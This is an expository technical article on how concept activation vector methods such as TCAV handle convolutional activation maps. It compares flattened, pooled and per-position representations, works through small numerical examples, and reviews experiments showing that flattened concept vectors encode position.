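# Flattened activation vectors and spatial descriptors in concept-based explanations of convolutional networks

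## What a convolutional layer outputs and how concept methods read it

An image classifier takes a picture and scores each class on a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "fire engine". Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which are chains of layers that each compute new numbers from the previous layer's numbers, starting with the pixels and ending with the class scores. The network learns these computations from labelled pictures, so the numbers inside it, called activations, have no predefined meaning. Concept-based explanations try to describe activations in familiar terms, such as stripes, wheels or fur.

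Saliency maps, an older family of explanations, colour each pixel by its influence on the class score. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) points out that even a faithful saliency map shows only where in the image the model focused, not what it found there. Concept methods describe what the model found, but whether they can also show where depends on how they handle the convolutional layer's output, a step that most descriptions pass over quickly. A concept method works with vectors (ordered lists of numbers), and a convolutional layer outputs a grid of them.

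### The activation map

A convolutional layer contains a set of filters, each a small block of weights, perhaps three cells wide and three high. The layer places a filter over one patch of its input, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds up the products. It repeats this across the input with the same weights, so each filter produces a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. This grid is called a channel, and a layer with C filters outputs C channels.

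The channels stack to form the activation map, which has H rows and W columns of positions, with C numbers at each position. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018, hereafter *Building Blocks*) pictures the map as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and the third for the channel. A single channel shows where one pattern occurs, while the C numbers at a position (i, j) summarize what all the layer's filters detected there.

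The running example is ResNet-50, a widely used classifier with fifty layers. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, its last convolutional stage outputs a map of 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 channels. The grid is coarse because several layers move their filters by more than one cell at a time. This step length is called the stride, and the strides of successive layers multiply. In ResNet-50 their product is 32, so neighbouring positions in the last map are 32 pixels apart in the image.

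Each position nevertheless depends on far more than a square of 32 pixels. Its receptive field is the part of the input that can influence it. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a simple chain of layers with filter widths k₁, k₂, k₃ and strides s₁, s₂, s₃:

r = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1)s₁ + (k₃ − 1)s₁s₂ + …

Three layers of width 3 and stride 1 give a receptive field 7 pixels wide, or 11 if the first layer has stride 2. Over dozens of layers, the width grows to 483 pixels in ResNet-50 and 1,311 in Inception-v3. In VGG-16, an older and shallower network, it is 212. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, the top left position of VGG-16's last map depends only on a square of about 122 by 122 pixels in the top left corner, a little more than a quarter of the image. In ResNet-50, each of the 49 positions in the last map can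 depend on every pixel.

A position still corresponds roughly to a patch of the image, though some pixels in that patch influence it more than others. Pixels near the centre of the receptive field have more paths through the network to the position than pixels at the rim, and Araujo and his co-authors cite measurements in which the influence falls off in a bell shape around the centre.

### What happens when an object moves

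Because the same filters run everywhere, a zebra that moves to the right in the picture produces much the same activations, further to the right in the map. The name for this property is equivariance. In *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) it has a compact formula. If I is the image, g a shift and f the layer, then

f(g(I)) = g(f(I)).

Shifting the input and then computing f gives the same result as computing f and then shifting the output. Invariance instead means that the output does not change, so f(g(I)) = f(I).

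People often confuse equivariance and invariance, and textbooks sometimes use one word for both. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) distinguishes them by where they occur in the network. Convolutional layers are equivariant to shifts, while invariance typically enters at the end through global pooling, which merges all positions of a channel into one number. Global average pooling does this by taking the average, and in many networks, including ResNet-50, only one linear layer follows it.

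Real networks are only approximately equivariant. The formula ignores the borders, where part of an object can slide out of the frame, and it assumes that a layer visits every cell, which is false when the stride is greater than one. For example, taking the larger number of each adjacent pair in the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row is first shifted by one cell, with the number that drops off one end moved to the other, the same operation gives 1, 1, 1, 1, which is not a shifted copy of the first result. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) therefore defines a weaker, periodic property that holds only for shifts by multiples of some number N. In a map with a total stride of 32, shifting the input by 32 pixels can in principle shift the activations by exactly one position, but shifting it by 10 pixels changes their values, because 10 pixels is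 not a whole number of positions.

### From example pictures to a concept vector

*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) loosely defines a concept as a vector that represents the activations of the inputs relevant to it. The standard way to obtain such a vector comes from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), which introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). The method does not require retraining the network or formally defining the concept. To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", an analyst collects pictures of striped things as positive examples and random pictures as negative examples. These pictures form the probe set.

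The analyst passes the probe set through the network and records the activations f(x) of one chosen layer for every picture x. If the layer has m numbers, each picture is a point in a space of m dimensions. A linear classifier then looks for a flat boundary with the striped pictures on one side and the random ones on the other. It does so by choosing weights v and an offset b such that

f(x) · v + b > 0 for striped pictures, and f(x) · v + b ≤ 0 for random ones.

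The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The vector v, called the concept activation vector (CAV), is normal to the boundary (at right angles to it) and points to the striped side. The separation is seldom perfect, and Nicolson and colleagues put the usual accuracy of these classifiers at 80 to 95 per cent. One later variant computes the CAV without a classifier, by subtracting the average activations of the negative examples from those of the positive ones.

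A good CAV shows that the layer's activations differ between striped and other pictures. It doesn't yet show that the network uses the difference. For that, Kim and colleagues turn to the directional derivative, the rate at which a class score changes when the activations move a tiny step along the CAV. Write h for the part of the network that computes the zebra score from the layer's activations, and let v have length 1. Then

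S(x) = limit, as ε goes to 0, of [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v.

The gradient ∇h gives how fast the zebra score rises with each activation. Suppose a layer had two activations, its CAV was (0.8, 0.6), and the gradient for one zebra photo was (0.4, −0.2). The directional derivative would be 0.32 − 0.12 = 0.20. It is positive, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for that photo.

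The TCAV score gathers these results over a whole class:

TCAV score = (number of zebra photos with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra photos).

If the derivative is positive for 85 of 100 zebra photos, the score is 0.85. Values near 1 indicate a mostly positive influence, values near 0 a mostly negative one, and 0.5 is neutral. The score depends only on the derivative's sign, so a concept that barely raises the zebra score in every photo gets the same 1 as a concept that raises it strongly. A concept with no effect gets 0, the same as one that lowers the zebra score in every photo.

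Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, against different random batches, and keep the concept only if a t-test shows that the resulting scores differ from 0.5. In one layer of the classifier GoogLeNet, the test rejected a high score for "dotted" in the zebra class, while "striped" passed. The test doesn't remove all instability. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) shows that a CAV stabilizes as the probe set grows, but that the score of a concept with almost no influence may not, because its derivatives are close to zero and a tiny change in the CAV flips their signs.

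Kim and colleagues tested how far TCAV scores can be trusted by comparing them with an approximate ground truth. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions. A network that stayed accurate must have relied on the object. The TCAV scores closely matched this ground truth. For cabs, the object scored higher than the caption in all four networks, and for cucumbers the object's score rose as the captions became less reliable. Fifty people who looked at saliency maps for the cab and other classes correctly identified whether the object or the caption was more important only 52 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

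The experiment is good evidence that TCAV can distinguish two concepts, but it provides little evidence about location. The captions were always at the bottom of the picture, so a direction for "caption" and a direction for "caption at the bottom" could have scored alike. S(x) is also a single number for the whole image, with no separate values for its parts.

### Three readings of one map

The formulas above treat f(x) as one vector of m numbers, but a convolutional layer outputs a grid of w × h positions with c channels each. Kim and colleagues say in a footnote that for convnets "a layer must be flattened", which turns the grid into a vector of m = w × h × c activations. The last map of ResNet-50 becomes a vector of 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 numbers. Its CAV has the same length, with a separate weight for every channel at every position.

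A linear classifier needs vectors as input, and pooling the activation map is an alternative to flattening it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), which uses CAVs to find misleading cues in training data, follows earlier work in taking either the maximum or the mean of each channel over the width and height of the map. This gives a pooled vector with one number per channel. The study treats the choice between maximum and mean as a setting to tune by experiment.

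The other alternative keeps each position as a separate vector. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes the last map of the ConvNeXt-Tiny network before global average pooling, which has 7 by 7 positions and 768 channels, and splits it into 49 vectors of 768 numbers. Each vector is one training example for a second network used to find recurring features. A vector that describes one position is called a spatial descriptor.

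The following sizes are for the ResNet-50 map and a probe set with 30 positive pictures, the number Kim and colleagues collected per concept for the class "dumbbell".

| Representation | From one picture | From 30 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Flattened vector | 1 vector of 100,352 numbers | 30 data points |
| Pooled vector | 1 vector of 2,048 numbers | 30 data points |
| Spatial descriptors | 49 vectors of 2,048 numbers | 1,470 data points |

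The 1,470 descriptors provide less information than 1,470 independent examples would, because positions in the same picture have overlapping receptive fields. Even so, the ratio of examples to weights is much lower in the first row, where 30 positive examples help determine 100,352 weights.

The flattened vector and the set of spatial descriptors contain the same numbers, and anyone who knows the order of the entries can convert one into the other. (*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses "flattening" for a table of positions by channels, which keeps each descriptor whole. Here a flattened vector is always one long vector.) They differ in what a method can treat as the same feature. For example, on a map with three positions in a row and two channels, an object might produce the pair (6, 3) wherever it stands, with zeros elsewhere. If the object is at the left, the flattened vector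 is (6, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0), and if it is at the right, the vector is (0, 0, 0, 0, 6, 3). The mean-pooled vector is (2, 1) in both cases. The spatial descriptors include (6, 3) in both cases, with a different position attached, so equivariance appears as an exact match between descriptors. Mean pooling also produces matching vectors but loses the position, while flattening preserves the position but gives the same feature different coordinates whenever it moves.

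The choice also matters to methods that need no list of concepts in advance. TCAV tests concepts that a person supplies. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) presents ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), which instead discovers candidate concepts by grouping similar pieces of images from one class. A person must still look at the groups to name them, as Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) note in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*.

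In both concept testing and concept discovery, the representation affects which concepts a method finds. For example, a method may find "stripes" as a single concept, or "stripes on the left" and "stripes on the right" as separate ones. The representation also affects where in the image the method places a concept, and how much that location can tell us about the evidence behind the classifier's decision.

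## What flattening does to a concept vector and its score

Flattening is exactly reversible, so it loses no information. Captum, a library of explanation methods, uses a single reshape command to turn each image's map into a vector before passing it to the concept classifier. Nicolson and colleagues reshape finished CAVs back into grids to inspect them.

Flattening therefore preserves the spatial information that pooling discards. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022), for example, keeps only a few statistics per channel and acknowledges that this loses spatial information.

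Flattening changes how a linear classifier treats the activations, because each entry of the vector gets its own weight. If the flattened ResNet-50 map lists all 2,048 channels of the first position, then all channels of the second, entries 1 and 2,049 hold the same channel at neighbouring positions, but the classifier isn't given that information. If an analyst shuffled the 100,352 entries of every vector in the same random order, a CAV computed by subtracting average activations would be shuffled in the same way, as would the gradient and the weights of a classifier with the usual penalty on large weights. The directional derivative would not change. TCAV on flattened vectors therefore makes no use of the grid, although the order of the entries still preserves it.

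With flattened activations, no single direction represents the concept at every position, and the method returns one score for the whole image instead of one for each position.

### The score as a sum over positions

Write aᵢⱼ for the C activations at position (i, j). Cutting the flattened CAV v at the same points gives a piece vᵢⱼ for every position, also with C entries. A flattened CAV is therefore a set of H × W channel vectors, 49 of them for the ResNet-50 map. Its match with an image is

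a · v = Σ aᵢⱼ · vᵢⱼ,

where Σ means adding up over all positions. The match determines on which side of the classifier's boundary an image falls. Divided by the lengths of the two vectors, it also measures how similar an image is to the concept. Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes this way with a CAV for "CEO", and the three most similar pictures showed pinstripes. A high value can come from one position with a very strong match or from many with a weak one.

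The directional derivative splits up in the same way. A small step ε along v changes the activations at every position at once, by εvᵢⱼ at position (i, j). If gᵢⱼ is the part of the gradient that belongs to this position, the step changes the class score there by about ε(gᵢⱼ · vᵢⱼ), and the whole derivative is

S(x) = Σ gᵢⱼ · vᵢⱼ.

Contributions from different positions can cancel in the score. For example, +3 from a zebra's flank and −2 from the grass give S(x) = 1, the same as +1 from the flank and none from the grass. *Gradient of activation arrays*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, quotes a version of the original TCAV code that flattens the gradient into one vector, sums over positions by taking its dot product with the CAV, and then keeps only the sign.

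Refinements of the TCAV score don't undo this addition. Besides the usual count of signs, Captum offers a magnitude score, which is the sum of the positive derivatives divided by the sum of the absolute values of all derivatives. For three images with derivatives 3, 1 and −1, the count gives 2/3 and the magnitude score gives 4/5. Schnoor and colleagues replace each image's count of 0 or 1 with a smooth function of S(x), so that a derivative near zero counts as about one half. Both methods distinguish between images more finely than the original score does, but they still start from S(x), which doesn't keep positions separate.

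Wang and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Concept Contribution Spatially*, see this as a practical problem when the object fills only a small part of the image, because the same sum includes background positions.

Printing the terms as a grid before adding them does not give a map of one concept, because every position has a different vector. If a₁₁ · v₁₁ is high and a₁₂ · v₁₂ is low, the image may have fewer stripes at the second position, or the probe pictures may rarely have had stripes there, so that v₁₂ never came to represent them. Where the length of vᵢⱼ, which Nicolson and colleagues call the spatial norm, is near zero, the position adds almost nothing to S(x) unless the gradient there is very large.

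### Pooling as a constraint

A pooled CAV looks like a different kind of object, because it has only C entries. Write P for the number of positions, ā for the average of the aᵢⱼ over all of them, and w for the pooled CAV. Then

ā · w = (1/P) Σ aᵢⱼ · w = Σ aᵢⱼ · (w/P).

The last expression is the match of a flattened CAV whose piece is w/P at every position, so a pooled CAV is a flattened CAV whose pieces are forced to be equal. Training a classifier on pooled vectors is the same as training one on flattened vectors under this constraint, except that the strength of the penalty on large weights changes. For the ResNet-50 map, the constraint leaves 2,048 free weights out of 100,352.

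*Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of the field, says that some successors of TCAV use pooling because complete activation maps take up a lot of memory. That reason is practical, but pooling also implies that a concept is the same wherever it appears in the image.

*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) computes a CAV from complete activation maps and then deliberately averages it over positions, to find which channels respond to the concept regardless of where it appears in the example pictures. It uses the difference of means, which subtracts average activations instead of training a classifier. Averaging over positions and over pictures gives the same result in either order, so one can pool the maps first or pool the finished CAV. With a trained classifier, the two orders may give different results.

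### A map with four positions

For example, an activation map might have 2 by 2 positions and two channels. The first channel is 1 where there are stripes and 0 elsewhere. The second is 1 everywhere in every image. All concept images have stripes in the left column only, and the random images have none.

The second channel cancels in the difference of means. The flattened CAV is (1, 0) at both left positions and (0, 0) at both right positions. Averaging over the four positions gives (0.5, 1) for a concept picture and (0, 1) for a random one, so the pooled CAV is w = (0.5, 0).

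A test image with stripes on the right has activations (0, 1) at the left positions and (1, 1) at the right positions. Its flattened match is 0 because the CAV is zero where the stripes are, and an image without stripes also gets 0. Its pooled match is (0.5, 1) · (0.5, 0) = 0.25, the same as for an image with stripes on the left.

The remaining option is to learn one vector from single positions. Wang and Lee do this by splitting the example pictures' maps into positions and giving each position its picture's label. Here, half the descriptors from the concept pictures are (1, 1) and half are (0, 1), so their average is (0.5, 1). The descriptors from the random pictures are all (0, 1). The difference between the averages is again (0.5, 0). This vector, applied separately to each position of the test image, gives 0.5 at both right positions and 0 at both left ones. It marks the column with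 the stripes, even though every striped example had them on the other side.

The two CAVs also give different sensitivities. Suppose the class score is the sum of the stripe values in the right column. The gradient is then (1, 0) at the right positions and (0, 0) at the left. The flattened CAV is non-zero only on the left, so every product gᵢⱼ · vᵢⱼ is 0 and the sensitivity is 0. The pooled CAV, applied at all four positions, gives a sensitivity of 0 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

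| Concept vector | Match, stripes on the left | Match, stripes on the right | Sensitivity of a class that depends on the right column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattened | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pooled | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Per position | 0.5 at each left position, 0 at each right | 0 at each left position, 0.5 at each right | 0 at each left position, 0.5 at each right |

The matches in different rows are on different scales, so they can only be compared within a row. Rescaling the CAVs to length 1 would not change the flattened CAV's sensitivity of 0.

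Because the TCAV score counts only positive derivatives, the flattened CAV scores 0 for this class and the pooled CAV scores 1. An analyst who saw the flattened score would conclude that stripes have no effect on the class or count against it, although the class depends only on stripes. In a real network the flattened derivative would rarely be exactly 0, and its sign would then depend on chance features of the probe set.

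Pooling can fail in the opposite way. If the class score is instead the stripes on the left minus the stripes on the right, the flattened CAV gives a sensitivity of 2. The pooled CAV gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which wrongly suggests that the class doesn't depend on stripes. Only the readings at single positions show the two opposing effects.

Both cases follow from one identity. Write v̄ for the average of the pieces vᵢⱼ and ḡ for the average of the gradients gᵢⱼ. Then

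S(x) = P(ḡ · v̄) + Σ (gᵢⱼ − ḡ) · (vᵢⱼ − v̄).

The first term is the sensitivity for a CAV with v̄ at every position. The second is positive when the class score responds most strongly where the CAV has most of its weight, and negative when it responds most strongly elsewhere. For the class that depends on the right column, the first term is 1 and the second is −1. For the class that subtracts the right column from the left, the first is 0 and the second is 2. Pooling the CAV removes the second term and leaves the first unchanged.

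### Trained classifiers

In the example, the pooled vector and the per-position vector were both (0.5, 0). With the difference of means, the two are always equal if each position takes the label of its image and all maps have the same size. This is because the average over all positions in all concept pictures equals the average of the pictures' pooled vectors, and likewise for the random pictures. The two approaches then differ only in whether the analyst applies the vector once to an average or once at each position.

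A trained classifier can find different directions for pooled vectors and single positions even when the difference of means is the same, because its weights also depend on how the data spread around their averages. Pooling removes some of the variation between positions. Suppose that uneven lighting adds 1 to both channels in one row of each image and subtracts 1 from both in the other, with the brighter row at the top in half of the concept pictures and half of the random ones. The second channel's constant value doesn't affect the result, so we can leave it out. In the pooled vectors the lighting cancels, and the first channel alone separates concept pictures from random ones. At single positions the first channel is ambiguous, because a striped position in the dark row has the value 0 while a bare position in the bright row has 1. Subtracting the second channel removes the lighting and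 recovers the stripes, so a least-squares classifier trained on single positions finds a direction proportional to (1, −1). The difference of means is (0.5, 0) in both cases.

The direction (1, −1) is the better detector at a single position, but Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Navigating Neural Space* that it is the worse description of the concept, because the second channel contains nothing about stripes. They call the signal in that channel a distractor, meaning a signal unrelated to the concept that the classifier's weights use to improve the separation. They tested this on concepts they could add or remove: timestamps on photos of skin lesions, extra brightness in X-rays of hands, and body parts of synthetic birds. Comparing pairs of images with and without the concept showed how it actually changed the activations. Over all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, the difference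 of means was closer to the direction of this change, while the weights of a trained classifier separated the two sets of images better.

The difference of means has also done well on stability. In the Cambridge thesis *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Martin (2019) compared ways of making CAVs and recommended this one because it reduced the variation in TCAV scores between runs and made both the CAVs and the scores more resistant to changes in the set of example pictures. Neither result removes the problem in the 2 by 2 example. The difference of means was exact there, but the flattened sensitivity was still 0 because the direction was tied to the left column.

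### When only average pooling and a linear layer follow

The last map of ResNet-50, followed only by global average pooling and one linear layer, is a special case in which the position-specific part of a CAV has no effect on the score. Let u hold the linear layer's 2,048 weights for "zebra", and b its offset. The zebra score is

h = b + u · ā = b + (1/P) Σ u · aᵢⱼ.

Raising an activation in channel c by a small amount therefore raises the score by that amount times u_c/P, whatever the position and whatever else is in the image. The gradient is gᵢⱼ = u/P everywhere, and

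S(x) = (1/P) Σ u · vᵢⱼ = u · v̄.

The sensitivity depends on the 100,352 numbers in the flattened CAV only through 2,048 averages, each taken over the 49 positions. Redistributing the weights among the positions leaves the sensitivity unchanged if these averages are preserved, but it can change the match a · v. The classifier may therefore separate the probe set partly by where the concept is, while the score does not depend on position.

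The formula also no longer contains the image x, so S(x) is the same for every zebra photo. Either all photos count as positive or none does, and each CAV gets a TCAV score of exactly 1 or 0. Nicolson and colleagues leave out the last convolutional layer for this reason, both in ResNet-50 and in their own smaller networks.

Averaging over many CAVs hides the problem but does not solve it. If an analyst trains 500 CAVs against different random pictures and each scores 0 or 1, a mean score of 0.85 means that the derivative was positive for 425 of them. The mean reflects uncertainty about the direction, not the share of zebra photos that stripes influence. Captum's magnitude score has the same problem, because it is also 1 or 0 when all derivatives have the same sign.

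The TCAV score is 0 or 1 because there is no non-linearity between the map and the class score. The concept's position doesn't matter because average pooling makes all positions share the same output weights. A network can have either property without the other. *Eigenspace Restructuring* (2021) contrasts networks that use average pooling with ones that flatten the last map and pass it to a linear layer, which has separate weights for each position. In a network that flattens the map this way, the TCAV score would still be 0 or 1, but the concept's position would matter.

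If the analyst differentiates the zebra probability instead of the raw class score that TCAV normally uses, the gradient varies from image to image, because the softmax function that converts class scores into probabilities is not linear. The TCAV score can then fall strictly between 0 and 1. The gradient is still the same at all positions within an image.

The special case may bear on a comparison by De Santis and colleagues. In a variant of the caption experiment by Kim and colleagues, they trained networks with six convolutional layers and a global average pooling layer on pictures with a letter tag in a random place. Accuracy on wrongly tagged pictures fell as tags became more common in training, yet TCAV gave high scores to both tags and objects in the networks trained on tagged pictures. De Santis and colleagues attribute this to TCAV using signs without magnitudes, which is correct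 but may be incomplete. If the scores came from the last convolutional layer, where they computed their own measure, and only a linear layer followed the pooling, then every CAV would have scored exactly 0 or 1. That would make the experiment a harsher test of TCAV than one in an earlier layer.

In earlier layers, the position-specific part of the CAV affects S(x) again. More convolutions follow these layers, along with non-linear steps that set negative values to zero, so the gradient at each position depends on what the image shows there and nearby. If the rest of the network ends in average pooling, and borders and strides have no effect, moving the zebra moves the gradient with it and leaves the class score unchanged. S(x) then also stays the same if the CAV has the same piece at every position, but it may change with a flattened CAV, because the pieces don't move with the gradient. In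 that case, the dependence of S(x) on the zebra's position comes entirely from the CAV.

### Places and arrangements

The same rigidity is useful when location is part of the concept. A flattened CAV can represent "a caption at the bottom" or "dark corners" by having large entries only at the corresponding positions. In the 2 by 2 example, the CAV correctly represented "stripes on the left" but was mislabelled "stripes". Nicolson and colleagues deliberately built CAVs for one side of the frame to test whether a class depends on where the concept is. A single channel vector has no access to the position's coordinates, so it can represent location only to the extent that the activations themselves contain information about it, for instance from the borders of the image.

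A flattened CAV can also represent a spatial arrangement. Suppose one channel responds to sky and the other to grass, each with the value 1 where its pattern occurs and 0 elsewhere. In a 2 by 2 map of an upright landscape, the channel values are (1, 0) at both top positions and (0, 1) at both bottom positions. Inverting the landscape swaps the rows. A flattened CAV with (1, −1) at each top position and (−1, 1) at each bottom position has a dot product of 4 with the upright landscape and −4 with the inverted one. The pooled vector is (0.5, 0.5) for both, so no pooled CAV can tell them apart, however it is trained. If upright landscapes are the concept pictures and inverted ones the negative examples, the difference of means is zero after pooling. The flattened CAV's average over positions, v̄, is also zero, so in a layer followed only by average pooling and a linear layer, every class has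 zero sensitivity to the concept "sky above grass".

A flattened CAV can represent only some spatial arrangements because it adds up evidence from fixed positions. A picture with sky in the top row and neither pattern in the bottom row still scores 2, half of the full value, because each part adds to the sum whether or not the other is present. The CAV also depends on where the concept appears in the frame. If it has learned a face in the centre, with eyes in the third row of the map and a mouth in the fifth, it will miss the same face two rows lower.

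A single channel vector can also capture some spatial arrangement. Each position has a receptive field of many pixels, and the layers before the feature map may have combined eyes and mouth into a channel for faces. The channel vector can then select that channel wherever the face is. But it cannot combine parts that the network still represents separately at different positions.

*Concept Embedding Analysis* describes a compromise between the two. Net2Vec, a method for locating concepts, applies one channel vector to one position at a time. Schwalbe and Schels (2020) extend this to small windows of neighbouring positions and use the same weights wherever the window is placed. A window of 3 by 3 positions on the last ResNet-50 map would need 18,432 weights, nine for each channel. A vector of such weights can represent eyes above a mouth if both fit in the window, and it still applies when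 the face moves by whole positions of the map.

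## Experiments showing that flattened concept vectors encode position

In the 2 by 2 example, the flattened CAV was tied to the left column because every striped example had its stripes there. Nicolson and colleagues looked for the same effect, which they call spatial dependence, in trained networks. A spatially dependent vector labelled "striped" represents stripes in one part of the frame.

### Defining and measuring spatial dependence

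A CAV can only depend on location if the layer's activations contain the location and the CAV picks it up. Nicolson and colleagues define each condition separately. A layer has a spatially dependent representation of a concept if some function φ recovers the concept's location μ from the activations a of every image that contains it:

φ(a) = μ.

The location is relative to the image frame and can be as simple as "left" or "right". Convolutional layers meet this definition almost automatically, because stripes on the left of an image mainly activate positions on the left of the feature map.

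A CAV v is spatially dependent with respect to left and right if

a_left · v > a_right · v

for every image with the concept on the left and every image with it on the right. In the 2 by 2 example, the two sides of the inequality are 2 and 0. In a real network a single odd picture could break it, so Nicolson and colleagues plot the matches for many images and look at how far apart the two groups lie.

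The spatial norm, the length of each piece vᵢⱼ, shows where a CAV has its weight:

‖vᵢⱼ‖ = √(sum of the squares of its C entries).

An analyst can split a flattened concept activation vector (CAV) by position and compute the length of each part. For the last ResNet-50 feature map, this reduces 100,352 numbers to a 7 by 7 grid, which can be viewed as a heat map. If the lengths differ substantially between positions, the CAV is spatially dependent.

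An analyst could also average the CAV's C entries at each position, but Nicolson and colleagues warn that this spatial mean can be zero where the CAV matters most. For example, if the entries at one position are (3, −3) and the gradient there is (2, −2), the position contributes 6 + 6 = 12 to the directional derivative. The mean of the entries is 0, while their norm is about 4.2. Nicolson and colleagues therefore use the norm by default, but keep the mean as an extra because the norm has no sign and can't show the direction of an effect.

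Uneven norms across the grid are evidence that a CAV encodes position, but even norms are weaker evidence that it does not. If the CAV's components are (1, 0) at one position and (0, 1) at the next, both norms are 1, although the CAV responds to a different channel at each position.

### Elements and the greyed-out photographs

Photographs are a poor test here because nobody knows exactly what a network trained on them relies on. Nicolson and colleagues therefore built a synthetic dataset called Elements. Each image is 256 pixels wide and contains four objects between 48 and 80 pixels in size. The standard version has six colours, five shapes (square, circle, triangle, plus and cross) and three textures (solid, spots and stripes). The program that generates the images also controls brightness and position.

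The classes are combinations such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles", and an image can belong to several at once. Because each image contains four objects, a network can find striped triangles only by registering that the stripes and the triangle belong to the same object. Detecting each somewhere in the image isn't enough. A small network with six convolutional layers reached 99.98 per cent accuracy on the standard version, so researchers know which concepts it must be using.

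For the experiments on location they added classes that also depend on where the object is, such as "striped triangles on the left". (Their appendix describes left and right classes for squares and top and bottom classes for triangles, which doesn't quite fit this example.)

The probe sets vary location in the same way. The positive pictures for "red" contain four red objects of random shape and texture. In the "red left" set, the objects appear only on the left, and there are matching sets for the right, top and bottom.

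Stripes are harder to move in an existing photograph, so for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), Nicolson and colleagues covered part of each probe picture with grey. They covered the middle to make "striped edges" and the edges to make "striped middle".

### What the norms and scores showed

The spatial norms matched the concept's position in the probe images. Averaged over 30 CAVs, the norms for "red" were even across the map, while those for "red left" were larger on the left and those for "red right" were larger on the right. In the ResNet-50, the norms for "striped edges" and "striped middle" also matched the position of the stripes. Some regions had norms close to zero, so they contributed little to the TCAV score.

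Position encoded in the vector affects the score only if the class also responds differently to different positions. To test this, they compared the TCAV scores of left and right CAVs. Their baseline, which they call the null, was the mean score of CAVs trained to separate one random set of images from another, and it is usually near 0.5. They counted a concept as significant if a t-test gave a p-value below 0.01.

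For the class "striped triangles on the left", the ordinary CAVs for "striped" and "triangle" scored high, as did the CAVs for "striped left" and "triangle left". The scores for "striped right" and "triangle right" often did not differ significantly from the null. An analyst whose probe set had all the stripes on the right might therefore have concluded that stripes do not affect the model's prediction of the class, even though every image in the class has them.

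Photographs sometimes gave similar results. For the ImageNet class "anemone fish", for instance, at least one concept scored above the null in one of its two versions (edge or middle) and below it in the other. These are selected examples, so they show that the reversal occurs but not how common it is.

Nicolson and colleagues also fine-tuned a vision transformer on the Elements images with location classes. This type of network splits an image into patches and passes information between all of them. The left and right CAVs again gave different scores, though the differences were much smaller than in a ResNet-50. The researchers describe this result as preliminary, and could not use spatial norms to examine the CAVs themselves.

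### Training a single CAV

The even grid for "striped" in the ResNet-50 shows norms averaged over CAVs that were trained with the same striped pictures but different sets of random ones. In each individual CAV that Nicolson and colleagues display, some positions have much higher norms than others, and the pattern changes with the random set.

A small example shows how this can happen. An activation map might have two positions and one channel that responds to stripes, with an average of 1 at both positions over the concept pictures. A few of the random pictures will contain something stripe-like, such as a fence. If the channel's average over the random pictures is 0.4 on the left and 0.1 on the right, the CAV, computed as the difference of means, is (0.6, 0.9). Another random set with the fences on the other side gives (0.9, 0.6). The concept pictures are the same in both cases, and the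 average of the two CAVs is (0.75, 0.75), which is equal at both positions.

If the class score rises with stripes on the left and falls equally with stripes on the right, the first CAV gives a sensitivity of 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 and the second gives +0.3. The TCAV score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, so an analyst using the first CAV would report 0 and one using the second would report 1.

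Trained classifiers can pick up such accidents even more easily. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained classifiers for 148 concepts on flattened maps from a late layer of ResNet-50, with 50 positive and 50 negative pictures for each. Every classifier separated its training pictures perfectly. With 100 pictures and about 100,000 weights, many boundaries do that, and which one a classifier learns depends on the particular pictures and the fitting procedure.

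A single CAV trained on flattened activations is therefore likely to weight some positions more heavily than others, even if the concept pictures are perfectly balanced. The usual TCAV procedure reduces this bias by repeating the training with many random sets and averaging the results. Schnoor and colleagues point out that averaging takes more computation and gives underconfident scores. Uses that need only one vector, such as ranking pictures by their match with a concept, don't benefit from averaging.

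Averaging over random sets also can't remove a bias in the positive pictures, which stay the same in every run. If all the striped examples have their stripes on the left, all 30 CAVs will encode that position, and their average will look stable despite the bias.

### A bias in the explanation, or a test of the model

Nicolson and colleagues draw two conclusions from these results. A probe set with stripes mostly in one place can mislead an analyst who wants to know about stripes in general. Analysts can also build such sets on purpose, each with stripes in a different place, and compare the scores to see whether a network treats stripes alike everywhere. This is more specific than the usual test for translation invariance because it covers one concept and one class.

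However, the choice of class images can affect the test's result, because the gradient depends on what each image shows. For example, a network might respond to stripes only where it also detects a triangle, and do so equally on both sides of the image. If an image contains one striped triangle, on the left, the gradient on the right is zero. A right CAV has nearly all its weight on the right, so its directional derivative is close to zero, while the left CAV's is positive. The scores therefore differ even though the network treats both sides alike.

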